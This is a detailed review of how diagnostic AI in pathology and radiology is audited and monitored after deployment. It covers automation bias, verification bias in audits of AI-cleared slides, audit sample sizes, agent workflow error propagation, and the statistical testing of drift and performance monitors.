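Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, tested an AI assistant for liver cancer. On difficult cases, pathologists were right 76% of the time without the assistant. With it, they were right 95% of the time when its output was correct and 31% when it was wrong. The 31% figure exaggerates the harm, because the cases the AI got wrong were probably harder for people too. A fairer comparison would use the pathologists' unaided accuracy on those same cases.

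Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing which outputs will be wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures show how large the effect can be, but not how often it occurs in practice, where the error rate and the consequences of a mistake are different.

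Recording an opinion first may reduce the harm. In another radiology study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). The fall was much smaller than in the mammography experiment, but the tasks and the AI feedback also differed, so this is weak evidence that committing to an opinion first helps.

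### What Articulate Pro found

The best evidence here on how AI output changes diagnoses in routine pathology comes from the second-read phase of Articulate Pro. Pathologists committed to a diagnosis before looking at the AI output. If the output differed from their diagnosis in a way that might matter, they had to obtain an extra stain or a colleague's opinion before signing the report.

Of the 21 diagnoses that changed, 19 changed only in grade, 12 upward and seven downward. The other two changed from benign, one to low-grade cancer and one to ASAP.

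In nine of the 19 grade changes, the final grade matched the software's. In the other ten, it matched neither the software's grade nor the pathologist's first grade. Four of these were compromises, such as Grade Group 4 when the pathologist had first assigned 3 and the software 5. In two others, the pathologist moved away from the software's grade. In about half of the changes, then, the software mainly prompted a second look. A laboratory that counted only how often the signed report matched the software's output would record these ten cases as software failures.

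The results don't show that all 21 changes were improvements. The colleague who gave the second opinion could see both the pathologist's diagnosis and the AI output, so the output could have influenced the colleague as well. Browning and colleagues chose this arrangement because it reflects normal practice, in which a pathologist asks a colleague a specific question about a case.

In the final phase, when pathologists could see the output from the start, the distribution of grades at each of the three hospitals did not differ significantly from the distribution before the AI was introduced. This gives some reassurance that there was no general shift towards higher grades, but it can't rule out automation bias. If pathologists followed the software's output and wrongly raised ten grades while lowering ten others, the distribution could stay the same.

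In a survey at the end of the study, three of the eight pathologists who responded were concerned that the AI might influence their grading, three were not, and two were neutral. Six said its grades matched their own in most cases. In the second-read phase, exact agreement had been 64% at one hospital and 51% at the other.

The pathologists considered the software most useful when it supported a benign diagnosis, and all eight agreed that it didn't generally miss suspicious areas. But in the second-read phase, the final diagnosis was benign in only 23 of the 30 cases the software cleared at one hospital, and 20 of 24 at the other. Most of the misses were ASAP, but two were cancers. Browning and colleagues advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue on every slide, because a pathologist who relied on the software in cleared cases could overlook the areas it missed.

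## Auditing cases that no pathologist reads

If a laboratory lets the software clear biopsies without a human reader, it has no pathologist's diagnosis to compare with the software's, and a missed cancer looks the same in the records as a correct benign result. To estimate how many cancers the software misses, the laboratory needs an expert to read some of the cleared cases.

### Why the reviewed cases give the wrong accuracy

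Suppose the software examines 12,500 slides, each from a different patient, and clears 10,000. Pathologists read only the 2,500 that it flags. The first column of figures shows the true values, which the laboratory doesn't know. The other columns show what the laboratory would calculate from the slides that someone has read.

| | Truth | Flagged slides only | Flagged slides plus 1,000 random cleared ones | Same slides, counting each cleared one ten times |
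|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Cancers cleared | 50 | unknown | 5 | 50 |
| Benign slides flagged | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 |
| Benign slides cleared | 9,950 | unknown | 995 | 9,950 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 100% | 99.5% | 95% |
| Specificity | 87% | 0% | 39% | 87% |

If the laboratory used only the flagged slides, it would find that the software had flagged every known cancer and every known benign slide. Statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects which patients get a confirmed diagnosis. Adding 1,000 randomly chosen cleared slides to the total without weighting them doesn't remove the bias, because pathologists read every flagged slide but only 10% of the cleared ones. Counting each audited cleared slide ten times corrects for this.

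The table is calculated for an audit that finds exactly the expected five misses. Five misses in 1,000 slides are compatible with about 16 to 116 misses among all 10,000 slides, so the laboratory could say only that sensitivity was probably between 89% and 98%.

The choice of denominator also affects how reassuring the miss rate looks. The software misses cancer in 0.5% of the slides it clears, but the missed cancers are 5% of all the cancers.

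The correction works only if the laboratory knows each slide's chance of review. Suppose clinicians ask for a second look at 200 cleared cases because the results surprise them, and these contain 10 of the 50 misses. A laboratory that treated the 200 as a random sample would estimate 500 misses in total.

### How many slides to audit

If the software misses cancer in a share p of cleared slides, the chance that n randomly chosen ones contain no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. An audit that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that p is zero. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean audit would have only a 5% chance:

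upper 95% limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If an audit of 300 cleared slides finds no missed cancers, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1%. Reaching 0.1% would take 3,000 slides with no misses. In the example above, a 1% miss rate among cleared slides would mean 100 missed cancers alongside the 950 flagged ones, so sensitivity could be only 90% even though the audit found no misses.

Small audits can also miss real problems by chance. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, an audit of 300 slides has a 22% chance of finding no misses, and an audit of 500 has an 8% chance. Detecting a change takes even more slides. If the odds of a miss doubled from that level, a CUSUM chart with a limit of 4.5 would typically need around 2,000 audited slides to signal. Audits can't replace charts of the inputs and outputs, which could react within days.

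These numbers are unrealistic for many hospitals. In the English prostate study, the software cleared 62 of 336 cases at one hospital. At that rate, it would clear about 185 of the 1,000 cases the hospital reports each year. Even if pathologists there read every cleared case, they would need over a year and a half to reach 300. The hospital could reasonably keep reading them all, since skipping them would remove less than a fifth of its cases. Several hospitals could pool their audits, but the pooled average could hide a fault at one of them. The laboratory should also sample patients instead of slides, because slides from one patient are often alike.

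### Reading more of the doubtful slides

A laboratory can find more misses for the same effort by concentrating on slides with scores just below the threshold. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 cleared slides are near the threshold. The laboratory reviews all of these and a random 190 of the other 9,500. Each of the 190 stands for 50 slides, so the estimated total is:

misses = misses found near the threshold + 50 × misses found among the 190

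If the audit finds 40 misses near the threshold and one among the 190, the estimate is 90 misses, or 0.9% of cleared slides. If it finds none among the 190, the estimate is 40. This makes the estimate erratic. If there were actually 40 misses near the threshold and 10 among the other slides, the true total would be 50, but the estimate would be 40 about 82% of the time and 90 or more otherwise.

The table gives the standard deviation of the estimate for three ways of allocating 690 reviews when the true total is 50. Smaller values are better.

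| Where the 50 misses are | All 500 near the threshold, 190 others | 250 near the threshold, 440 others | 690 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 near the threshold, 2 elsewhere | 10 | 9 | 26 |
| 40 near the threshold, 10 elsewhere | 22 | 16 | 26 |
| 10 near the threshold, 40 elsewhere | 44 | 29 | 26 |

Reviewing all 500 helps the most patients if the misses cluster there, because the expert finds all of those cancers in time to correct the report. But moving 250 of the reviews to the other slides gives a more precise estimate of the total in all three rows. If most misses are far from the threshold, a simple random sample does best.

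A laboratory's misses may be far from the threshold, because models can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar tissue. If the 190 include no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is still 1.6%, or nearly 150 missed cancers among the 9,500.

If the product returns only flags, the laboratory can't select slides by score. It could instead read more of the benign results from patients with a suspicious MRI scan, as long as it records each case's chance of selection.

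### Hiding the AI result from the auditor

Auditors who know that the software has cleared a slide may be more inclined to call it benign, through automation bias, and so confirm some of the misses they were supposed to find. Hiding the software's output isn't enough if the audit list contains only cleared slides, because the auditor can work out the result. The laboratory should mix in flagged slides, preferably within an ordinary day's work, so that the auditor reads every slide in the usual way.

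Even a blinded expert makes mistakes, which matter a lot when misses are rare. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 cleared slides with five cancers among them, recognises 80% of cancers and wrongly suspects cancer in 1% of benign slides. The auditor would report about 14 misses, but only four would be real. A second expert or an extra stain can remove most of the ten false reports. To estimate how many cancers the auditor overlooked, a second expert also needs to read some of the slides that the auditor called benign.

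### The 10% rule for cervical smears

Laboratories in the United States already audit negative results made by people. Cytotechnologists screen cervical smears for early signs of cancer, and federal rules require a supervisor or another experienced cytotechnologist to re-examine slides from at least 10% of the cases called negative. New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2021) applies the 10% to each cytotechnologist separately, which helps a laboratory see when one person makes more errors than the others. A laboratory could likewise audit negative results separately for each version of its software and each scanner.

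Under the federal rules, the re-examination also helps determine how many slides each person may screen. A laboratory could similarly limit the share of cases its software may clear until audit results justify a higher limit.

Rescreening a random 10% of negative smears misses most individual errors. If 10,000 negative smears include 50 that should have been positive, the sample contains about five of them. A reviewer who recognises 80% of errors would find four, leaving 46 women with a wrong result. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, describes an additional measure, targeted rescreening of negative smears from women who tested positive for human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancers.

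Mixing random and high-risk cases in one sample can distort the error rate. The New York standard requires random selection but also requires the sample to include patients at increased risk. Suppose that 10,000 smears contain 50 errors, 25 of them among 500 high-risk women, and the laboratory re-examines all 500 high-risk smears and a random 500 of the rest. A perfect reviewer would find about 26 errors in 1,000 smears, or 2.6%, although the true rate is 0.5%. Counting each lower-risk smear 19 times would correct this.

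A fixed percentage is also a poor way to set audit size, because precision depends on the number of slides audited. If a laboratory clears 500 slides, a clean audit of 10% leaves an upper limit of 5.8%. If it clears 100,000, the limit is 0.03%.

### The British debate about normal chest X-rays

Radiology is closer than pathology to letting software issue reports by itself. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether British hospitals could let AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. One product, from Oxipit, has a European CE mark for this use. UK regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign the report, so the paper concludes that the practice is currently illegal there. Those regulations don't cover glass slides, but the paper also cites data protection law, which lets people opt out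 of significant decisions made solely by automated processing and could affect pathology too.

Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals can no longer run discrepancy audits, which look for differences between readers, once radiologists stop reporting the images the AI calls normal. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of these images. They don't think hospitals can rely on adverse event reports, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

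The group also worries that radiologists who see only abnormal images could lose confidence in recognising normal ones. It suggests adding some normal X-rays to their lists at random. These X-rays could also serve as the blinded audit sample.

The benefit of autonomous reporting may be smaller than it first appears. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which thresholds chosen for autonomous reporting gave sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28–67%. At 28% specificity, radiologists would still have to read 72% of the normal X-rays. Studies also disagree about whether a "normal" X-ray may show minor or long-standing changes. An audit needs a fixed definition of "normal", or its miss rate will depend on who reads the images. Prostate pathology would face the same problem with ASAP, the category for suspicious but inconclusive areas.

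### A prostate MRI service with fewer second readers

A less drastic change is to keep one human reader and remove the second. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a radiology service in Shanghai that did this for low-risk scans. Previously, two radiologists read every prostate MRI scan, and a third settled disagreements. The hospital then introduced ProAI, which estimates the risk of clinically significant cancer. Only one senior radiologist read the scans that ProAI rated as low risk, while high-risk scans still had two readers.

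Of 1,051 patients in the first half of 2024, 676 had one reader instead of two. Wu and colleagues report that this reduced the workload by 32% (676 of 2,102 readings). The figure leaves out readings to settle disagreements and is based on the number of readings, not the time they took, although low-risk scans may be quicker to read.

The remaining radiologist seems to have been essential. In 56 of the 676 low-risk cases, the radiologist disagreed with ProAI. Doctors biopsied 42 of these patients and found significant cancer in 17. Wu and colleagues interpret these as cancers that ProAI had found and radiologists had missed, and their discussion places them among the high-risk cases. But their results section lists them as low-risk, which would mean that the radiologist had found them and ProAI had missed them. If the results section is right, fully automatic clearance would have missed at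 least 17 (7%) of the 241 significant cancers found in that period.

The number of cancers missed by both ProAI and the radiologist is unknown. Only 462 of the 1,051 patients had a tissue diagnosis within the three-month follow-up, and patients with suspicious scans were presumably more likely to have one. The share of patients with a confirmed significant cancer was 22.2% before the change and 22.9% after it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison involves different patients and would not show a small rise in missed cancers.

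### What pathology laboratories automate now

Pathology software mostly sorts or supports work that a person still signs. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) names a few products authorised by the US regulator, including Paige Prostate, Ibex's second-read tool and the Genius Cervical AI algorithm for cell samples. *The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (El-Khoury and Zaatari, 2025) describes a pilot in NHS Wales that uses another Paige product to triage cases from several organs.

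MSIntuit CRC looks for signs of microsatellite instability in slides of bowel cancer. This instability results from faulty DNA repair and can affect treatment. The software helps a laboratory decide which tumours should have a confirmatory test first. If a laboratory tested only the tumours that the software flagged, the software's accuracy figures would have the same verification bias, even though a pathologist had read every slide. The laboratory would also need to test a random sample of the unflagged tumours.

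### How an early error spreads through an agent workflow

A newer kind of software, called an agent, uses a language model to choose each step, call other programs and act on their results. In pathology, an agent might look up the patient's history, run several image models, order stains and draft the report. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed such agents in *Agentic systems in computational pathology*. They found none with regulatory clearance for autonomous diagnosis, and most of the evidence was retrospective.

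Ngo and colleagues sketch a workflow for new bowel cancers, which many laboratories test for missing DNA-repair proteins:

1. The pathologist drafts a diagnosis of bowel cancer.
2. The agent searches earlier reports. If the patient has had bowel cancer before, the workflow stops.
3. Otherwise, the agent checks whether the draft already includes the protein test.
4. If not, it orders the stains and waits for the results.
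5. The case returns to the pathologist, who adds the results and signs the report.

Suppose an earlier report mentions a family history of bowel cancer, and the agent records this as the patient's own history. The workflow stops at step 2. If only orders need human approval, nobody is asked to approve anything, because the agent proposes no order. A second agent that proofreads the report might see the recorded history and conclude that the test was correctly omitted. The patient could then miss a suitable treatment because of one misread phrase, even though every later step followed the rules.

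Small error rates also add up across steps. A workflow with five steps, each right 98% of the time, is right only about 90% of the time if errors are independent and no later step corrects them.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied how errors spread in systems where several language models discuss a case. They ran six of these systems on 14,400 benchmark cases, some of them pathology images, and had another model check each step. In one pathology case, an agent chose the right answer but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the group unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. For an image of cervical tissue, one system assembled expert agents in radiology, internal medicine and surgery, but none in pathology.

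The checking model found claims unsupported by the text or image in 16.6% of cases. Zhu and colleagues report that it detected 96.5% of failures across all types, judged against human experts. But they chose equal numbers of cases that the model had flagged and cleared, which causes verification bias. Across all ten types of failure, 48 of the 200 flagged cases were false alarms and six of the 200 cleared cases were misses. If these rates applied to unsupported claims, the true share of cases containing them would be about 15%, close to the reported 16.6%, but the model would have detected only about 83% of those cases.

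### What to log and check in an agent workflow

An audit needs to check how an agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself, because an agent can reach the right answer by an invalid route. *ClinLens* (2026), a test of agents that analyse hospital data, found 111 submissions that did this. In 840 of 1,010 records, the first error was in choosing which of the patient's episodes of care to analyse. A similar mistake in pathology would be using slides from an earlier biopsy.

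The individual steps of a faulty analysis can look plausible too. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) describes a radiology agent comparing brain scans from two dates. The agent aligned images with reasonable software commands, but it mixed comparisons between dates with comparisons within one date, and then misjudged the patient's response to treatment. The log of commands showed where the analysis had gone wrong.

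The table applies these lessons to a pathology workflow. It draws on recommendations by Ngo and colleagues and Lu and colleagues.

| Step | What to log | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Select the case | Patient, specimen and slide identifiers | That they match the laboratory's records and no slide is missing |
| Run image models | Model version, threshold, score and regions examined | That the slide suits the model and the model has examined enough tissue |
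| Retrieve history | The passage used, with its date and source | That the passage supports the recorded fact |
| Order a stain or decide not to | The facts and rule used, and who approved it | The rule again, using ordinary software, and whether an order already exists |
| Draft the report | The source of each statement, and every edit | That the source supports the statement |

The regions examined matter because some agents look at only part of a slide to save time. Lu and colleagues warn that these agents may miss small or scattered findings, such as isolated tumour cells, and that existing benchmarks haven't measured how often this happens. A pathologist may therefore approve a report about tissue that neither the agent nor the pathologist has examined closely.

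A log of steps makes some errors easier to see than others. In the user study *From Review to Reuse* (2026), which wasn't about medicine, people who saw a diagram of an agent's work could spot missing or misdirected steps. The diagram helped them little with false content, such as an invented place in a CV. A pathologist would likewise need to see the relevant part of the slide to know whether a finding of "no invasion" is true.

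Conformal prediction can limit the error rate of a single image model, but Lu and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't extend to a whole chain of decisions. Ngo and colleagues recommend stopping the workflow for human review if important information is missing or contradictory.

They also warn that an approval click is "theater" if the reviewer can't understand the proposal or has no time to challenge it. They suggest tracking the approval rate for each kind of proposal, and say that steps with very high rates may be suitable for more automation. But a high rate could also mean that reviewers have stopped checking. A laboratory should therefore have experts review a random sample of approved proposals, without seeing the earlier decision, before it removes an approval step. The sample should also include cases in which the agent decided that no action was needed, since nobody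 had to approve those.

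## How monitors are tested

Audits are slow, so laboratories rely on faster checks and charts to decide when to look for errors. To judge one of these monitors, a laboratory needs to know whether the monitor detects a change, whether that change makes the AI less accurate, and whether acting on the alarm leads to fewer wrong diagnoses. Researchers can test detection with stored images alone. To measure the AI's loss of accuracy, they also need the correct diagnoses, and to measure the reduction in wrong diagnoses, they need staff who respond to real alarms.

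### A detected change can be harmless

A radiology experiment tested monitors with harmless changes, similar to the bluer slides described earlier. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used two public models that look for disease on chest radiographs. The last step of each model computes every output as a weighted sum of 1,024 image features, and some changes to the features cancel out in these sums. If a score is simply crowding plus blueness, for example, raising crowding by 1 and lowering blueness by 1 leaves it the same. For any shift v, this formula gives the part that can't affect the outputs:

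v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wv

W holds the weights, which are (1, 1) in the example. A shift of (2, 0) would raise the score by 2. The formula turns this shift into (1, −1), which doesn't change the score.

Badea and colleagues applied harmless shifts of this kind in six tests. A monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. In two further models, they shifted the features so that every output rose by a fixed amount, which made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The larger shifts always set off the output monitor, but none set off the feature monitor.

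The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and brightness. Across the first two models, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 58 of 60 tests and the output monitor in 31. The main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for disease, 0 for no disease). The size of the feature shift predicted this harm no better than assuming the average harm every time, while the change in the average predicted probability roughly halved the prediction error. When the researchers measured harm by AUC instead, the feature shift was the better predictor, so a claim that a monitor detects harm should specify how harm was measured.

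The first two models had average AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the group had set in advance, so the rankings might differ for better models. But the result for harmless shifts follows from the algebra and does not depend on the model's accuracy.

### Measures for checks on single cases

Researchers test a check that assesses individual cases by running it on ordinary and problem cases and measuring how well it separates them. They usually summarise the result with the AUC, also called the AUROC. The AUC doesn't show how many cases a laboratory would have to review at a particular cut-off, so many papers also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection. To calculate this rate, researchers set the cut-off so that the check recognises 95% of one group, then measure what share of the other group it wrongly includes.

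Papers differ on which group of slides they use to set the cut-off. ZIO's developers chose a cut-off that passed 95% of familiar slides, then counted the unfamiliar slides that also passed. A laboratory may be more interested in how many familiar slides it would have to flag to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Suppose that scores are normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar slides, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 for unfamiliar slides. The AUROC is then 0.91.

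| Cut-off | Ordinary slides flagged | Unfamiliar slides passed |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 95% of ordinary slides | 5% | 25% |
| Catches 95% of unfamiliar slides | 61% | 5% |

Both rows describe the same detector. A laboratory that scans 1,000 slides a day would have to review about 600 ordinary ones to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones, and few laboratories would accept that workload.

Some checks determine whether to use the AI's prediction. For these, researchers can draw a risk-coverage curve, which plots the AI's error rate (risk) against the share of cases it answers (coverage). They sort the test cases from highest to lowest confidence, then recalculate the error rate as they add each case. In this example, the AI makes 40 errors on 1,000 slides.

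| Coverage | Errors | Risk | Risk if the AI abstained at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 80% | 8 | 1% | 4% |
| 90% | 18 | 2% | 4% |
| 100% | 40 | 4% | 4% |

A perfect check would reach zero risk at 96% coverage by withholding only the 40 wrong predictions. The Swedish prostate study reported the equivalent of two points on a risk-coverage curve for ordinary biopsies. Risk was 1.8% at full coverage and 0.2% at 78% coverage.

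A low curve doesn't necessarily mean a good check. An AI that makes only 20 errors and abstains at random has a risk of 2% at every coverage. This is lower than the risk of the AI in the table at full coverage, even though the random abstentions are useless. The curve also leaves out any mistakes pathologists make on the returned cases.

### False alarms, delay and power

For monitors that follow the whole stream of cases, the number of false alarms per year is easier to plan for than an average run length. A CUSUM chart that averages one false alarm every 168 days gives about two a year.

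Short tests give poor estimates of the false alarm rate. In Badea and colleagues' study, one monitor raised two false alarms on 30 unchanged samples, which is compatible with a true rate of 1% to 22%. At one check a week, that is between zero and 11 false alarms a year.

Detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. If a weekly test on fresh slides has a 50% chance of detecting a change, the average delay is two weeks, but four tests in a row would miss 6% of such changes. Researchers should report how many changes the monitor never detected, because averaging only the detected ones makes the monitor look faster than it is.

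Power is the chance of detecting a change of a given size with a given number of cases. Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many cases. If software normally flags 36% of cases, about 95 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, but detecting a rise to 43% with the same power takes about 375. The English hospital with 80 prostate biopsies a month would need about five weeks to collect 95 cases and almost five months to collect 375.

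In an earlier study of retinal photographs, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) measured the power to detect several kinds of shift. They used 130,486 images and an AI that detects diabetic eye disease. For each shift in the table, they replaced the usual mix of patients with a single group. They trained a classifier to tell old images from new ones, using 1,000 of each, then used it to test further samples for a difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The last two columns give the AI's accuracy in the new group. In the usual mix, its sensitivity was 66% and its specificity 98%.

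| All new images show | Detected with 10 test images | Detected with 100 | Detected with 500 | AI sensitivity | AI specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 36% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 96% |
| The lowest acceptable image quality | 14% | 81% | 100% | 66% | 97% |
| Women | 6% | 8% | 4% | 66% | 98% |

The shift that was easiest to detect raised the AI's sensitivity. The shift to women was very hard to detect, but with 30,000 training images the test detected it 79% of the time. A manufacturer with enough data could therefore get repeated alarms about a change that made no difference. Some harmful shifts were also easy to detect. For example, the test always detected a shift to white patients only, for whom sensitivity was 54%.

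These simulated shifts are much larger than most real ones, because a clinic rarely switches overnight to a single group of patients. The classifier also needs 1,000 training images from after the change, so it couldn't raise an alarm after the first 100 new patients. Koch and colleagues recommend testing a monitor on past shifts in a deployed product before using it live.

Another earlier study, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), used 239,235 chest radiographs from a Canadian hospital group and replaced part of a sample with patients of one kind. With samples of 4,000 images, a monitor that combined image features and model outputs detected the change when 5% of the sample was replaced with patients aged 18–35, but it took 30% for patients over 65. For men, it took 40%, and with samples of only 500 images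 the monitor didn't detect even a 50% replacement. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain why some groups were so much easier to detect, a difference that a single figure for power would have hidden.

### Many charts and rare faults

A laboratory that runs many charts will get frequent false alarms even if each chart is fairly reliable. If 20 independent charts each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and staff can expect 52 false alarms a year. If the charts use the same slides, their false alarms will tend to cluster in the same weeks, but the expected total is still 52.

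A Bonferroni correction would lower each chart's false-alarm risk to 0.25% and the weekly chance of any false alarm to about 5%. But a chart with an 80% chance of detecting a particular change at the 5% level would have about a 41% chance at 0.25%. Kore and colleagues didn't correct for the number of tests they ran, so chance may explain some of their detections.

Even a single chart can give mostly false alarms if harmful shifts are rare. Suppose that 1 week in 100 has a harmful shift, and that the chart gives an alarm in 90% of those weeks (its sensitivity) and no alarm in 98% of the other weeks (its specificity). The table shows what would happen in 10,000 weeks.

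| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No harmful shift | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 288 alarms, or 31%, would be right.

Even this is optimistic if researchers measured specificity only on unchanged slides, because harmless shifts cause alarms too. If another 10 weeks in 100 had a harmless shift, and the monitor signalled in 90% of those as well, false alarms would total 1,078 and only 8% of all alarms would be right. Tests of specificity should therefore include harmless shifts, such as a new scanner that changes the colour of the slides but not the AI's accuracy.

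### Six test designs

The table shows which of the three questions each design can answer.

| Design | Detects a change? | Measures harm? | Measures benefit? | Leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial blur or colour change | Yes | With diagnoses | No | Whether real faults look the same |
| Same slides on two scanners | Yes | With diagnoses | No | New stains, new patients, gradual change |
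| Held-out hospitals | Yes | With diagnoses | No | Change over time, the effect of each cause alone |
| Replay of a dated event | Yes, with the delay | With diagnoses | No | Other events, staff response |
| Silent running | If a change occurs | Once diagnoses arrive | No | Staff response |
| Live use | If a change occurs | Once diagnoses arrive | With a comparison group | Rare faults, unless many hospitals take part |

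*Artificial changes* are easy to make, and researchers know exactly when each one began and how large it was. But real faults may look different. For example, software usually blurs the whole image evenly, while a scanner may lose focus only where the tissue is thick. Tests can also overstate a monitor's performance if its developers tuned it on the same artificial faults that they used to test it.

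*Scanning the same slides on two scanners* isolates the effect of the scanner. A laboratory can also do this to align scores. It should also scan some slides twice on the old machine to see how much two scans normally differ. This design suits pathology better than radiology, where repeating a scan would expose patients to X-rays a second time.

*Held-out hospitals* provide real differences, but usually only a few, as in Guan and Zhou's test with two. An older radiology study, *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, used a similar design, suddenly switching a model to images from other equipment makers, other age groups or another department. The drift test responded to every switch, most strongly to new equipment. Every switch also lowered the model's AUC, so the study can't show whether the test would respond to a harmless one.

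*Replay* means running a monitor over stored data as if the cases were arriving day by day. Kore and colleagues replayed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Their combined monitor detected the beginning and end of the first wave, with some delay, while the model's AUC barely changed. They conclude that hospitals shouldn't rely on accuracy alone to detect changes in their patient population.

The steady AUC is weak evidence that the shift was harmless. It was an average over up to 14 findings, and in another experiment by Kore and colleagues, such averages moved by less than 3% while the results for individual findings varied more. They also used software to extract the diagnoses from written reports, and it might have made different mistakes once the reports began to describe a new disease.

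*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger replay, which used health records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals instead of images. The monitor tracked the outputs of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. It detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, and these changes lowered the model's AUC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The choice of time window could determine whether the monitor passed or failed a test on the same event. It found no shift when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but it found one in April 2020 when they used a 14-day window.

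Subasri and colleagues also tested retraining the model whenever the monitor raised an alarm. They report that this worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and that it raised the AUC by 0.44 compared with an unchanged model during the pandemic. The 0.44 figure is hard to believe and may be a misprint. AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, but they report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for various groups of patients. They also seem to have chosen the retraining settings using the same 18 months of data as the test, which would exaggerate any gain. They call the evaluation prospective, but it was a simulation on stored records, so it can't show a benefit to patients.

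In *silent running*, the monitor is used on current cases but its results don't affect patients, as in AIRAQc's first trial. This gives a realistic false-alarm rate and can reveal practical problems such as lost files. However, a harmful shift may not occur during the trial, and staff don't have to decide what to do about an alarm.

*Live use* is the only design that can show whether alarms help. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that their team at the Mayo Clinic has released 17 algorithms into radiology practice, and that few published accounts describe practical experience of monitoring. Measuring the benefit would require a comparison, such as switching on the alarms at only half of the hospitals in a trial. If each harmful shift lasted a week and affected 1 week in 100, one hospital would have about one every two years. A trial with 20 hospitals would have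 about ten a year, five of them at hospitals with alarms.

### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Most hospitals don't monitor their AI in a way that would allow any of these measurements. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal statistical tests. If a test has a stated false-alarm rate and power, the hospital, the vendor and the regulator can agree in advance on what counts as a failure, and anyone can repeat the analysis.

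They propose one set of tests for changes in the data and another for a fall in performance:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is the model's performance before deployment, M₁ is its performance now, and τ is the largest acceptable fall. The hospital assumes that performance has fallen by no more than τ (H₀) until the data provide strong evidence against this. If it finds such evidence, it looks for the patients most affected. For hospitals that run many tests, Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control the expected share of alarms that are false. These methods are usually less strict than a Bonferroni correction.

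The performance test needs correct diagnoses, often many of them. Suppose sensitivity was 95% before deployment and is now 88%, and the acceptable fall is two percentage points. The hospital would need about 190 confirmed cancers for an 80% chance of detecting that the fall is larger than acceptable. That means confirming the diagnosis for about 240 patients if 80% of its biopsies are positive, or about 3,800 if only 5% are.

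A test with few cases will often miss a serious decline. With 20 confirmed cancers, the same test would detect a fall in sensitivity to 85% only about a third of the time. The paper describes this kind of test as useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but failing to detect a decline doesn't demonstrate that performance was sustained. To show that, the hospital would have to reverse the hypotheses and assume an unacceptable fall until the data ruled one out.

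Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that diagnoses are often late, expensive or unavailable, and treat this as an open problem. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a study outside pathology, shows the effect of delay. With 300 cases a day, the alarm came soon after the model got worse if the correct answers were available immediately, and several days later if they took a week. If they took a month, no alarm came during the simulation, which covered only about 33 days. In a longer simulation, the alarm would probably have come about a month late.

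One suggested solution is to use surrogate labels, which stand in for the correct diagnosis and are easier to obtain. In pathology, the obvious surrogate is the signed report, but automation bias can lead pathologists to accept the AI's errors, which makes the AI seem more accurate than it is. The test would still have its stated false-alarm rate for disagreement with the report, but it would no longer measure the AI's accuracy.

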